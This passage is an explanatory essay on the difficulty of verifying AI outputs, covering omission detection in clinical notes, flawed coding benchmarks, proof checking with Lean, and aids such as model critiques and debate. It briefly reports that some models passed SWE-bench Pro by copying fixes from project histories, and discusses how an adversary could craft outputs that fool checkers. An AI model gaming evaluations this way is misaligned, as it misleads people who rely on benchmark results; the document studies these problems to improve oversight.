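The costs support the claim that building the list is most of the work. The full procedure cost 45 cents per note, with 19 per cent spent on extracting the facts, 71 per cent on auditing and grading them, and 10 per cent on comparing the list with the note. Reusing the list for several notes on the same consultation lowers the cost to 14 cents each. The single prompt cost under 5 cents, and the simplest judge less than half a cent.

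One objection is that the fact-by-fact method might do well because its list of facts from the transcript resembles the list the researchers used to define the test's answers. Fox and colleagues reply that a cruder list-based method, with separate prompts and a different model extracting the facts, did about as well. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the fact-by-fact method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and the physician sided with the fact-by-fact method every time. However, ten cases are few, and the physician is one of the paper's authors. The researchers accept that nobody independent has labelled the omissions in their test.

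The thresholds no longer worked on 261 notes from real scribes. The fact-by-fact rule caught 51.7 per cent of the notes with a confirmed omission but also flagged 22.4 per cent of the notes that a panel had cleared. Real notes leave out more facts than the carefully repaired ones, and some that the panel cleared may have been incomplete. When the rule flagged a note with a confirmed omission, it identified the same missing fact as the panel in about three quarters of cases.

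The fact-by-fact score was much worse than an ordinary judge at detecting added or altered content (0.661 against 0.939), because a note that invents a fact can still contain everything on the list. A checker who ticks off each of the bridge report's key points would find the missing ban but could overlook an invented recommendation in the same summary.

### Judging an item and listing all the items

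Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, help explain why the wording of the question matters so much. They showed models a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version, the model judged one word at a time, and in the other, it listed every word that fitted the rule. The words and the rule were the same, so a model that could do one task should have known enough to do the other.

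The scores work as in *AbsenceBench*, except that 1 is perfect:

| Model | Judging each word | Listing all the words that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.599 | 0.259 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.769 | 0.483 |
| GPT-5.1 without reasoning | 0.932 | 0.673 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without reasoning | 0.961 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning | 0.999 | 0.964 |

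Every model was better at judging than at listing when it had to answer immediately. The smaller models understood the rule, since they could write it as a short program almost perfectly. Some of the smallest model's trouble was with copying, as 42 per cent of the words it listed were not on the list it had been shown. A model with 14 billion parameters almost never made this mistake, but it was still far worse at listing than at judging.

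Reasoning almost closed the gap, presumably because the model could go through the words one by one before answering. It helped less when there was no simple rule to apply. When models wrote tests for a program from a description of what it should do, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 considerably but did not help GPT-5.1.

To find omissions, a checker has to work out for herself what the summary should include. Almost anyone would correctly answer "Does the council need to know about the lorry ban?", but a checker who is asked "Is anything missing?" has to think of the lorry ban first. She therefore faces the same difficulty as the writer, and if the same model does both jobs, it may well overlook the same points twice.

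Chen and colleagues also had models review finished lists of words with a given meaning, after adding two wrong words or removing two right ones. The 7-billion-parameter model found 71 per cent of the added words but only 10 per cent of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter model found 37.5 per cent of the missing words, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions to each list that was already complete.

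GPT-5.1 had much higher detection rates, but it often flagged omissions almost regardless of whether there were any. On the 15-word lists, it caught 94.3 per cent of the planted words and 63.6 per cent of the missing ones. It also proposed removals on 64.0 per cent of the correct lists and additions on 54.4 per cent. Subtracting those false alarms leaves an advantage of 30.3 points for planted words and 9.2 for missing ones, and the latter is within the margin of error.

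If reviewers mainly catch what is present, repeated review will tend to make an answer more accurate but not more complete. A reviewer of the bridge summary might remove the bearing claim in one round and a doubtful figure in the next. Both changes would make the summary more faithful, but it would still omit the lorry ban. Chen and colleagues saw something similar when models wrote answer keys for school test questions and then reviewed them. The errors in those keys included 316 missing answers and 33 wrong ones. This is weak evidence, because the model that diagnosed the errors often contradicted itself when it graded the same item again.

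The bridge checker has one advantage over someone hunting for synonyms, because every point that could be missing is somewhere in the 40 paragraphs. Instead of listing the points all at once, she can ask of each paragraph whether the council needs it. This is tedious, and she has no rule as clear as "contains a double letter" for deciding.

### Do people miss omissions too?

The attention explanation is about transformers, but people also find absences hard to notice. In *Search Asymmetry* (1985), the psychologists Anne Treisman and Janet Souther had people look for a circle with a line through it among plain circles. This took about the same time regardless of the number of circles. When people looked for a plain circle among circles with lines, the search took longer with each added circle. A feature that is present can catch the eye, but people seem to have to inspect items one by one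 to find the one that lacks it.

In *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), people saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how likely each was. Some got a diagram that left out several major causes. They should have added the probability of those causes to the branch marked "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. People seemed to treat the diagram they had as nearly complete, much as one of Lai and colleagues' participants deferred to the summary they had been given. This is a good reason to list the important points before looking at the summary.

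Fox and colleagues did not test people, but they cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. This suggests that people miss most omissions but, unlike the model judges, are not especially bad at catching them compared with other errors.

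That comparison is less reliable than it looks because the physicians reviewed the messages without seeing the source. They could notice an omission only if their medical knowledge led them to expect the missing information, such as a warning about a common side effect. Fox and colleagues report that human detection rates in published studies range from about 25 to 92 per cent, with higher rates on easier tasks.

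### When is a missing point a fault?

A checker can also notice that something is missing and decide that it doesn't matter. Suppose two people check the bridge summary for a contractor who will paint the railings, and both notice that it leaves out the lorry ban. One decides this doesn't matter, since the contractor has no say in traffic rules. The other records an omission, because the contractor will probably bring equipment across the bridge in a lorry.

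Fox and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement between models. Without written guidance, two leading models that graded the importance of the same details had an agreement score of 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric that defined the grades, two models from different families scored 0.662. The two comparisons used different models and different sets of facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference.

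Suppose two checkers each pick the ten paragraphs of the bridge report that the council most needs. If they picked at random, they would share two or three. With agreement of 0.177 they would share about four, and with agreement of 0.662 they would share seven or eight. At the lower agreement, a summary that fully covered one checker's ten paragraphs, and only those, would lack about six of the other's. This is only an illustration, because the models sorted facts into three grades instead of picking ten paragraphs.

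The physician on the team graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades. The grades matched for 14 facts and were one level apart for the other six. But of the seven facts the models graded critical, the physician graded only three critical. An independent clinician used the same rubric on twelve other findings, matching the existing grades on nine and differing by one level on the other three.

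The physician also graded ten facts whose absence had triggered the rule for critical omissions. At first, the physician considered only one critical. After reading the model's reasons, the physician accepted six as critical, often because the rest of the consultation made the fact more important than it looked alone. All ten were at least worth recording. Some remained borderline, such as a normal result from checking a patient's pulses. The physician said that "if the pulses were absent i think it would be critical", but that a normal result mattered less.

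This kind of disagreement does not explain most of the judges' failures. When the judges compared a complete note with one missing a fact that the graders called critical, the best of the eight designs ranked the complete note higher only 68.3 per cent of the time. The *AbsenceBench* models failed to notice missing lines in a task where importance played no part. But disagreement does affect how much weight to give any count of omissions. In their companion study of notes from three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues found that the share of notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8 to 96.5 per cent, depending on how strict a standard they used.

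A stricter standard catches more omissions but also raises more false alarms. When the researchers widened their rule to include facts graded as supporting, one level below critical, it caught 59.0 per cent of the notes with an omission. It also flagged 35.7 per cent of the notes without one, because good notes routinely leave such facts out. Likewise, a checker who demands everything that any reader might want will reject many summaries whose writers made sensible choices, while a checker who demands only what everyone agrees is necessary may accept a summary that its own reader would find incomplete.

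## Why is checking easier in mathematics and code, and when is it not?

A teacher can mark a sum against an answer key, a computer can run a program on test cases, and a proof assistant can check a formal proof step by step. None of these checks requires knowing much about how the author found the answer, whereas anyone checking the bridge summary has to reread most of what its writer read. But passing one of these checks does not by itself prove that the answer is right, and someone had to prepare the check beforehand.

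### What a pass proves

If an answer key is correct, any final answer that matches it is correct too. The reasoning may still be wrong, because a pupil can guess or make two mistakes that cancel out. Answer keys suit questions with a single answer, even if it can be written in a few ways that are easy to recognize as equal, such as 0.5 and ½.

Suppose the council accepts the engineers' recommendation and sets a weight limit of 7,500 kilograms to keep lorries off the bridge. A programmer writes software for a barrier that should rise for any vehicle at or below the limit and stay down for the rest. A council officer who can't read code can still test whether the barrier rises for 3,000 kilograms and stays down for 20,000. If the program passes, she knows that it handles those two weights correctly. A computer could also quickly simulate every whole number of kilograms up to 44,000, which would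 prove the program right for all of those weights but wouldn't cover heavier ones.

A proof can cover every weight at once. Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and results it has already accepted. (It warns that a proof is incomplete if the author has filled a gap with the word "sorry".) Lean can also check proofs about what a program does, so the programmer could prove that the barrier never rises for a vehicle over the limit. The officer wouldn't have to follow the proof, only decide whether it proves the right thing. Here it doesn't, because a barrier that never rises would satisfy the same theorem.

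The checks disagree about which of these four programs are acceptable:

| What the program does | The two tests | Every weight up to 44,000 kg | Proof that the barrier never rises over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | Pass | Pass | Possible |
| Keeps the barrier down at exactly 7,500 kg | Pass | Fail | Possible |
| Never raises the barrier | Fail | Fail | Possible |
| Subtracts 65,536 from any weight that large, so that 70,000 kg counts as 4,464 | Pass | Pass | Impossible |

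The council needs the theorem that the barrier rises if and only if the vehicle weighs at most 7,500 kilograms. Only the correct program satisfies it. To see that the weaker theorem falls short, the officer has to notice that it leaves out the vehicles that may cross. This is hard in the same way as noticing that a summary leaves out the lorry ban, but she has one line to think about instead of forty paragraphs.

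Writing about companies that build automatic provers, Alperen Keles argues that even a perfect prover does not supply the right theorems. Software that translates a requirement from English into a formal language, he adds, has to guess wherever the English is vague. He doubts that any two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato distinguish finding true statements about a program from checking statements already written down, and prove a precise version of the common belief that finding them is harder.

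### Who does the work

Wei treats preparation as a way to make a task easier to check. Reading code to see whether it works is tedious, but anyone with a good set of tests can check it quickly, which is how the programming-exercise site Leetcode works. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones will confirm many answers immediately, but someone still has to look up any name that isn't on it.

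Whether this saves effort overall depends on how many answers the checker has to judge. Suppose it takes an hour to write thorough tests for the barrier program, a minute to run them, and 20 minutes to read a program instead:

| Programs to check | With tests | By reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 64 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 1,000 | 18 hours | 333 hours |

A developer who trains a model may collect thousands of attempts at one problem, so the hour spent writing tests is worthwhile. The council needs only one barrier program and would get its answer sooner by finding someone to read the code, though it could reuse the tests whenever the programmer changed something.

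Summaries are usually in the council's position. Most documents need only one summary, and someone would have to read all 40 paragraphs of the bridge report to list its key points, which would be the counterpart of a test suite.

### When the tests are wrong

People who build programming benchmarks (standard sets of problems for comparing models) often reuse existing tests instead of writing new ones. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems, each taken from a real fix to an open-source Python project. A model receives a description of the fault and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail until the fault is fixed, and others check that the rest of the project still works.

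The programmers who wrote those tests wanted to check their own fix and did not have to allow for other good ones. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept the 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) still reports material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent) that the company later audited. The audit covered problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, so the share in the whole set is probably lower, but those 82 alone make up 16 per cent of the 500.

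In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One set of tests for pylint, a program that looks for mistakes in Python code, imports a function called "get_annotation". That name is not in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one fix to the mathematics library sympy corrected three faults, but the description covers only one. Models often corrected that fault and then failed the tests for the other two. The description was in effect an incomplete summary of the job, and the reviewers in 2024 had approved it.

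OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found that 200 of these were broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so some of those may be broken too.

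Some of these tests are too weak and pass fixes that do only part of what the task asks for. The engineers chose this as the most common problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, while the figure from the agent-assisted review was 4.1 per cent. The two reviews differed more on this than on any other kind of fault. That fits the evidence that models have trouble noticing when something is missing, though the engineers were also generally more willing to call a task broken.

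A program can also pass sound tests without showing the skill people want to measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. The copied code may have worked well enough for a project that needed the fix, but the pass is no evidence that the model can repair a fault by itself.

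### Checking without a key

Much of mathematics has no answer key because nobody knows the answer yet. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Two mathematics sites supplied 308 of them. Scoring models on these questions requires a checker that works without a key.

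To find out how good such a checker could be, Nie and colleagues had models judge answers to 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with known answers, without showing them the correct answers. OpenAI's o3 answered 20 per cent of the questions correctly, but it judged other models' answers correctly 65 per cent of the time. Across the main models they compared, skill at judging rose faster than skill at answering.

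The apparently large gap in raw scores is misleading here too, because most answers to such hard questions are wrong. When Nie and colleagues compared ways of checking, about 65 of the 500 answers were right. Rejecting every answer unread would therefore have scored 87 per cent, and none of their checkers did better.

The table shows how four of the checkers behaved, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The last column estimates how often each checker would pick the right answer from a pair with one right and one wrong, if it chose the answer it accepted and guessed at random when it accepted both or neither.

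| Checker | Right answers accepted (of 65) | Wrong answers accepted (of 435) | Accuracy | Right picks from a mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked once | 59 | 386 | 21.6% | 51% |
| o3, asked once | 51 | 195 | 58.1% | 67% |
| o3, better instructions, majority of three verdicts | 42 | 114 | 72.6% | 69% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, several stages, both must approve | 16 | 24 | 85.4% | 60% |
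| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 87.0% | 50% |

The most elaborate checker first had to work out from the answer what the question must have been, then look for errors of fact and logic, and then judge whether the answer was correct. It repeated each stage three times and needed a unanimous verdict every time. It has the best accuracy of the four, mostly because it rejects almost everything. It would be worse than a single question to o3 at choosing between two answers. (That does not make it useless, since Nie and colleagues wanted to spare human experts from reading wrong answers, and it passes only 40.)

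On this estimate, o3 would choose correctly in about two thirds of mixed pairs, which is within the range Wan and colleagues found for models choosing between a faithful and an unfaithful summary. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but it provides no evidence that hard exam questions are easier to check than summaries when there is no answer key.

The unsolved questions were harder still. A version of the staged checker that used only o3 accepted 144 answers to them. Human experts could settle 91 of these and found 10 correct. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent works, which the checker had missed.

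Professional mathematicians have a similar problem with long proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on ten research-level problems and says that, unlike proofs for competition questions, such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

Formal proofs change what an expert has to check. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that the company published a 249-page manuscript together with Lean proofs of all ten results, and that none of the proofs contains a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A mathematician who trusts Lean can read the ten formal statements and the definitions they rely on, and decide whether they match the manuscript's claims, without checking the argument in the manuscript. But someone first had to translate the mathematics into Lean.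 OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped to formalize the proofs and that they take responsibility for their correctness.

### A model that can check but not solve

Some problems need neither a key nor a proof, because the question contains everything needed to check an answer. Suppose an inspector wants to visit ten bridges once each and end where she began, and some of the roads between them are closed. There are 181,440 possible round trips. To check a proposed one, she looks up whether its ten roads are open. With twenty bridges there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips, but a check takes only twenty lookups. Mathematicians call a round trip that uses only open roads a Hamiltonian cycle.

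Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small, one-billion-parameter model on this problem. Each training example described a network and gave two routes through it, one valid and one not. They scored each route by how much more likely the model was to write it after this training than before. On new networks, the valid route got the higher score in 99.3 per cent of pairs. When the model wrote routes itself, none were valid, even for the networks it had trained on.

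A model can use its own chances of writing an answer to judge answers well, yet almost never write a valid one itself. This is possible because the score is a ratio: the answer's probability after training divided by its probability before. Suppose the untrained model writes a valid route one time in a billion, and training triples the probability of every valid route while leaving the invalid ones almost unchanged. Every valid route now scores higher than every invalid one, so the score separates them perfectly, but the model still writes a valid route only three times in a billion.

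Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. If a judge has to score right answers above wrong ones by a margin δ, the chance of writing a right answer need not grow by more than a factor of e^(δ/β), where β is a constant that sets the scale of the scores. In the example, δ/β is about 1.1.

This gap in accuracy is very clear, but it depended on an automatic check that summaries lack. A short program can tell whether a route is valid, so the researchers could label as many training pairs as they liked without human judgement. The result also comes from one artificial task and one small model.

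The experiment bears on how widely Wei's verifier's law holds. In its strongest form, the law is that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Keles objects that a model can learn very little from some easy checks. His example is factoring a number into primes, where a wrong attempt is quick to reject but gives no hint of how close it came, so a model has nothing to improve on. In chess or programming, a model can compare two failed attempts and learn from the better one. Wei's list of helpful conditions includes being able to rank solutions by quality, although he notes that most benchmarks work without it.

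### Is checking easier in general?

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that people generalize too much from problems like the round trip, which belong to NP and are therefore quick to check by definition. He gives an example where checking is harder than writing. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, since it only has to print a word and end. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether any given program will stop, as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains. If there were one, someone could write a program that applied it to itself and then did the opposite of whatever it predicted.

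The programming newsletter Computer Things observes that a correct "yes, this program stops" does have a proof that anyone can check. If the author says that the program stops within 1,000 steps, the checker can run it for 1,000 steps and see. This is a certificate in the same sense as the bearing's load test, and it too exists for only one of the two answers, because running a program for any number of steps cannot show that it will run for ever.

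An early commenter replied that the post's example depends on borderline cases. Someone asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can easily make one twelve inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the person who ordered it can ask for a taller one instead. Likewise, someone who orders a program that finishes can reject any program that doesn't obviously finish. Another commenter suggested demanding a proof with each program and rejecting any proof that was too hard to follow.

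The reply was that this argument fails against an adversary, who looks for cases that will fool the checker. The customer sends back a program only if she doubts it, so an adversary will look for programs that are wrong but raise no doubts. On this view, writing secure software is easier than establishing that someone else's software is secure. Everyday checking seems easy partly because nobody expects it to catch everything. Reviewing a scientific paper takes less work than writing one, but few people would feel competent to do it if the penalty for missing an error were death.

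The first commenter replied that few would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating work to AI needs only a reasonable chance of catching a bad result. The commenter added that an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere while a defender has to guard everything, but that confirming a flaw is usually easy once someone points it out. The commenter cited a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, where even laypeople can see the trick after someone explains it. A third participant objected that confirming one flaw after another never shows that none remain.

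I think both sides are right about different things, and the bridge summary shows where their disagreement matters. The officer can send back anything doubtful, as advised, but the bearing claim gives her no reason for doubt, and the writer can support it with a genuine quotation. No adversary is involved, but an ordinary writer who stopped reading too early has the same effect.

Rejecting anything without a proof is much safer for a formal theorem, because Lean will not accept a wrong proof, however cleverly written, unless Lean itself has a fault. The adversary can exploit only the wording of the theorem. The bridge summary has no comparably short proof to demand.

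### Easy and hard checks within one subject

If the advantage came from the subject, it would hold for all of mathematics and all of code, and for no questions about texts. It does neither:

| Subject | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Do these two primes multiply to this number? | Is this number the product of exactly two primes? |
| Mathematics | Does the final answer match the key? | Is this long proof in ordinary prose correct? |
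| Code | Does the program pass these tests? | Is the program free of security flaws? |
| Text | Does the summary have at most 100 words, and does it mention lorries? | Does the summary omit anything the council needs? |

In the last three rows, the difficulty of checking depends on how precisely someone has specified success. A word limit is as mechanical to check as a test suite, although it applies to a text. No one has written down the council's needs or a full list of the ways software can be insecure. Nie and colleagues left specialized checks out of their general-purpose checkers, but they expect much stronger checks to be possible wherever a field has formal rules, such as Lean for proofs, hostile test cases for code, and conservation laws for physics. They say building such a check often means finding the field's formal specification and turning it into statements a machine can test.

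An exact specification does not always make checking easy. "The product of exactly two primes" is precise, and someone can make such a number by multiplying two primes, but a commenter on Wentworth's post points out that checking it from the number alone means factoring it. The checker has the definition but lacks the evidence, which the person who made the number can supply by handing over the two primes. The checker then only has to confirm that both are prime and that they multiply to the number.

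Wei's sum of two 900-digit numbers is a different exception. The definition of a right answer is exact and all the evidence is available, but checking takes as long as adding because adding is already quick. The checker has to look at all 1,800 digits, since changing any one of them would change the total. Shortcuts such as comparing remainders after division by nine, which schoolchildren do by adding up the digits, need less arithmetic. They still involve reading every digit, and the remainder check misses about one in nine random wrong totals.

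The bridge summary has both problems. Nobody has specified exactly what it should contain, and finding a good one takes a careful reading of 4,000 words rather than a long search. If the council listed exactly what it wanted to know, that would remove the first problem, and two checkers would have much less to disagree about. But a checker would still have to read the report to find out what the engineers had concluded about the bearing.

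## What makes checking a summary cheaper, and what does each aid leave undone?

On the assumed figures, an unaided checker of the bridge summary spends 17 minutes reading the report and 5 comparing the two texts, before she looks for omissions. Researchers have tried several ways to shorten this, but an aid saves time only if the checker lets it replace some of her own work, and people responsible for the result may refuse. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts for 24 cases about as good as their own reports and changed only an estimated 8.3 per cent of the content. They still did not report a significant saving in time. The researchers attribute this to physicians' clinical responsibility, which they can't delegate and which obliges them to verify everything. The evidence is thin because it rests on three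 people's impressions rather than measured times.

### Quotations and retrieved passages

A quotation beside each claim shortens the first of the checker's three jobs, finding support. If the writer quotes one paragraph for each of the eleven claims in the bridge summary, the checker can read all eleven paragraphs in under five minutes, but still has to do the other two jobs.

Saunders and colleagues retrained their model to give supporting quotations with each critique of a summary, which people could jump to by pressing a button. This saved a little under a minute per summary and had no effect on the number of critiques people found. A much cruder aid, which highlighted the longest run of words shared by the critique and the passage, saved almost as much time. So the benefit seems to have come from taking people to the right place in the text, and a simple program can do most of that.

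A newer trial compared passages with the full text. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people judge answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it found. An AI system had apparently extracted the answers from three popular science articles, and about 30 per cent were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most distinctive words with the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

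| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Judgements that were right | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| A model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The last column is not in the paper, but it follows from the two before it if exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Chance could explain the differences in overall accuracy but not the differences in acceptance. The differences in acceptance also matter more, because a group that accepts nearly every answer will have fairly high overall accuracy when most answers are right.

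The paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time without leading people to accept more wrong answers. But by the same calculation, this group rejected about 16 per cent of the correct answers, against 9 per cent for people with the whole article. Metropolitansky and Larson's model that read only selected passages also tended to reject claims whose support lay elsewhere.

The explanations did the most harm. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they prompted that model to justify the answer. It still sometimes objected to a wrong answer. More often, it seems, people read a one-sided argument for the answer and mistook it for an impartial assessment. Explanations that argue both for and against an answer might do less harm, and the researchers suggest trying them.

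The trial suggests that quotations help, but mostly with simple claims. When the answers were lists or summaries, participants judged them more accurately with the full article than with the explanations. They may also have done better with the full article than with the paragraphs, but that difference could be chance. The wrong answers were also of a kind that one paragraph can show to be wrong, such as Canada instead of Scotland. For the bearing claim, a search for matching words would find paragraph 6 but might miss paragraph 31. Participants also did not have to say what an answer left out.

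### Splitting a summary into claims

Splitting a summary into claims makes the checker look at every part of it, which guards against approving a summary because most of it is right. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, automated this at Elicit, a company that makes research software. A language model first breaks the summary into claims. For each claim, it then estimates the probability that the source supports it, and the method multiplies these probabilities to get the probability that the whole summary is correct:

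P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

Suppose a summary makes fifteen claims and the model gives each a 97 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all fifteen are right is 0.97¹⁵, or 63 per cent. There is therefore more than a one in three chance that something in the summary is wrong, even though the checker might have accepted any one of the claims at that confidence. For the eleven claims of the bridge summary, the chance that all are right would be 72 per cent.

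Multiplying is right only if errors in different claims are independent, which George and Stuhlmüller assume "for simplicity". If all fifteen claims depend on a single table that the writer either read correctly or didn't, they are all right or all wrong, and the summary is fully correct 97 per cent of the time. If no two errors ever occur together, the figure is 55 per cent (100 − 15 × 3). The same fifteen estimates are therefore compatible with anything from 55 to 97 per cent. Errors in real summaries probably cluster somewhat, because a writer who overlooks paragraph 31 will get every claim that depends on the load test wrong. The product would then underestimate the chance that a summary is fully correct.

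The researchers used 1,000 examples to choose a cut-off for the product, which partly corrects for this. But one cut-off can't suit summaries of every length. If the model has 97 per cent confidence in every claim, a 50 per cent cut-off passes a summary with 22 claims and fails one with 23. The same cut-off passes a three-claim summary in which the model gives two claims 100 per cent and the third only 60 per cent. For someone correcting the summary, the least certain claim is more useful than the product.

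The paper also appears to print the rule backwards. As printed, the rule classifies a summary as containing an unsupported claim if the product is *greater* than the cut-off. But the product is the probability that the summary is correct, so the rule makes sense only with "less than". The printed version would reverse every verdict and reduce accuracy from the reported 76.2 per cent to 23.8 per cent.

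That accuracy comes from 4,000 summaries in HaluEval, the benchmark whose faithful summaries nobody checked. With GPT-4, splitting the summary into claims scored 76.2 per cent, against 75.5 per cent for asking the model to reason step by step about the whole summary, a difference within the margin of error. With the weaker ChatGPT, splitting scored 71.2 per cent against 61.2 per cent. When ChatGPT listed the claims and checked them all in one go, it scored only 63.3 per cent, so most of the gain came from asking about each claim separately. Asking separately takes more computation, because the model has to read the evidence again for each claim.

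To reduce the checking needed for summaries of scientific abstracts, the researchers compared each sentence only with the abstracts it cited. They then reviewed about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with all of the "supported" ones, but only 66 per cent of the "unsupported" ones. A human checker could therefore skip the claims GPT-4 approved and check only the rest. This pattern may not hold on other material, and checking a claim only against the abstracts it cites won't reveal that a different abstract disagrees.

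People found the same work difficult. The company's non-expert contractors agreed with each other on unsupported claims only 38 per cent of the time. George and Stuhlmüller thought that without GPT-4's comments they would have missed many of the errors themselves, such as a claim that two abstracts supported a finding when only one did.

Splitting a summary into claims doesn't help a checker find omissions, and multiplying the claims' scores means that omissions raise the summary's score. Each claim the writer deletes removes a number below 1 from the multiplication, so the result goes up, and a summary with no claims would score 100 per cent.

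### Critiques from a model

A critique can help with any of the three jobs, because a good one points the checker to a flaw she can confirm in seconds. Saunders and colleagues ran the main experiment on whether critiques help people check summaries. They gave people a passage of up to about 2,900 words and a summary of one topic in it, and asked for as many critiques as they could think of. People had no time limit and were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. They worked alone half the time, and otherwise also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's estimates of their helpfulness, which they could adopt or edit.

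The summaries came from the model, from people trying to write good ones, and from people who had planted a hard-to-spot flaw. Six people checked each set of three summaries, so that nobody saw the same passage twice. The writers of the misleading summaries later judged whether the checkers had found the planted flaw and whether their other critiques were valid.

| | Alone | With model critiques |
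|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries that people faulted | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The figures for planted flaws each have a standard error of about five points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, which suggests that people weren't accepting whatever the model proposed. But because they made more critiques, the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Someone who sends a summary back whenever there is a critique would therefore send back more good summaries too.

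People took about as long to check a summary with help as without it, or slightly longer because they had more critiques to write down. In an earlier pilot, people working alone took 6.27 minutes and found 0.74 critiques, people with four model critiques took 5.82 minutes and found 1.06, and people with eight took 6.26 minutes and found 1.31. The time spent per critique therefore fell from about eight and a half minutes for people working alone to under five for people with eight model critiques. A checker could in principle save time by stopping once she had found as much as she would have found alone, but she has no way of knowing when that is.

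Saunders and colleagues found that people worked faster when choosing between summaries than when listing flaws. Critiques written by other people made those choices more accurate, but the improvement from the model's critiques was so small that it could have been noise, and the researchers dropped the experiment.

Most of the model's critiques were about coverage, meaning things the summary should have mentioned, and coverage was also where people gained most. That seems to contradict the evidence that models are bad at noticing omissions. Part of the explanation may be that a short summary always leaves out a great deal, so a model can nearly always name a missing detail, but naming one that matters is harder. The largest increase was in minor critiques, though major and critical ones rose too. In a randomly chosen example from the paper, all five critiques of one summary were about the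 misspelling of "principles" as "principals", and two proposed the wrong correction.

Even with help, people missed 55 per cent of the planted flaws. The critic was trained on critiques by the same group of workers, so it may miss some of the same flaws they do. If a checker receives eight critiques of the bridge summary and none mentions paragraph 31 or the lorry ban, the checker learns nothing about either from them.

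### Debate

In a debate, a second party argues against the answer and a judge decides. In the simplest version, a model writes an answer, the same model or another one criticizes it, and the judge accepts the answer only if the critique fails. The judge then only has to assess the critique.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether such a rule would pick the honest summary over the misleading one. Without a human judge, they had the model write several critiques of each summary and scored the summary by the critique the model rated most helpful, so that a strong critique counted against it. They compared this with asking the model directly whether the summary had any flaws. The critique-based score improved as the model wrote more critiques, but it levelled off below what the direct question achieved.

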